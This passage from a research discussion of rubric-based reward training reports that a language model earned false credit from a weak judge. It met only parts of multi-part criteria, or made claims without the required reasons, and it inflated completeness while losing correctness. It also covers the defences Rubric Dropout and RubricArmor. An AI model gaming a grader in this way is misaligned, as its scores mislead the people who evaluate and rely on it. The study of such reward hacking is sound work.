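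With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, many of the model's apparent gains were false. The three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at first and 65% by the end of training. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A third of all false credits went to responses that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Another sixth went to responses that made the required claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification the criterion also required. A rubric for cogency would need many criteria of both kinds, such as "gives evidence and explains why it supports the conclusion".

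Even the stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Using the rubric, the three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.85 points lower and conciseness 2.91 points lower.

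The rubric's weights probably explain the decline. About 90% of the weight was for including things such as facts or disclaimers, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. The share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell by 2.0. With those weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the reward and the second subtracts less than 0.2. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

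*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the simple defence of ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step. This raised a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training. A repaired rubric for arguments would need criteria for faults such as inferring that one event caused another just because it came first. Those criteria would need enough weight that an argument couldn't offset a fault by adding another claim.
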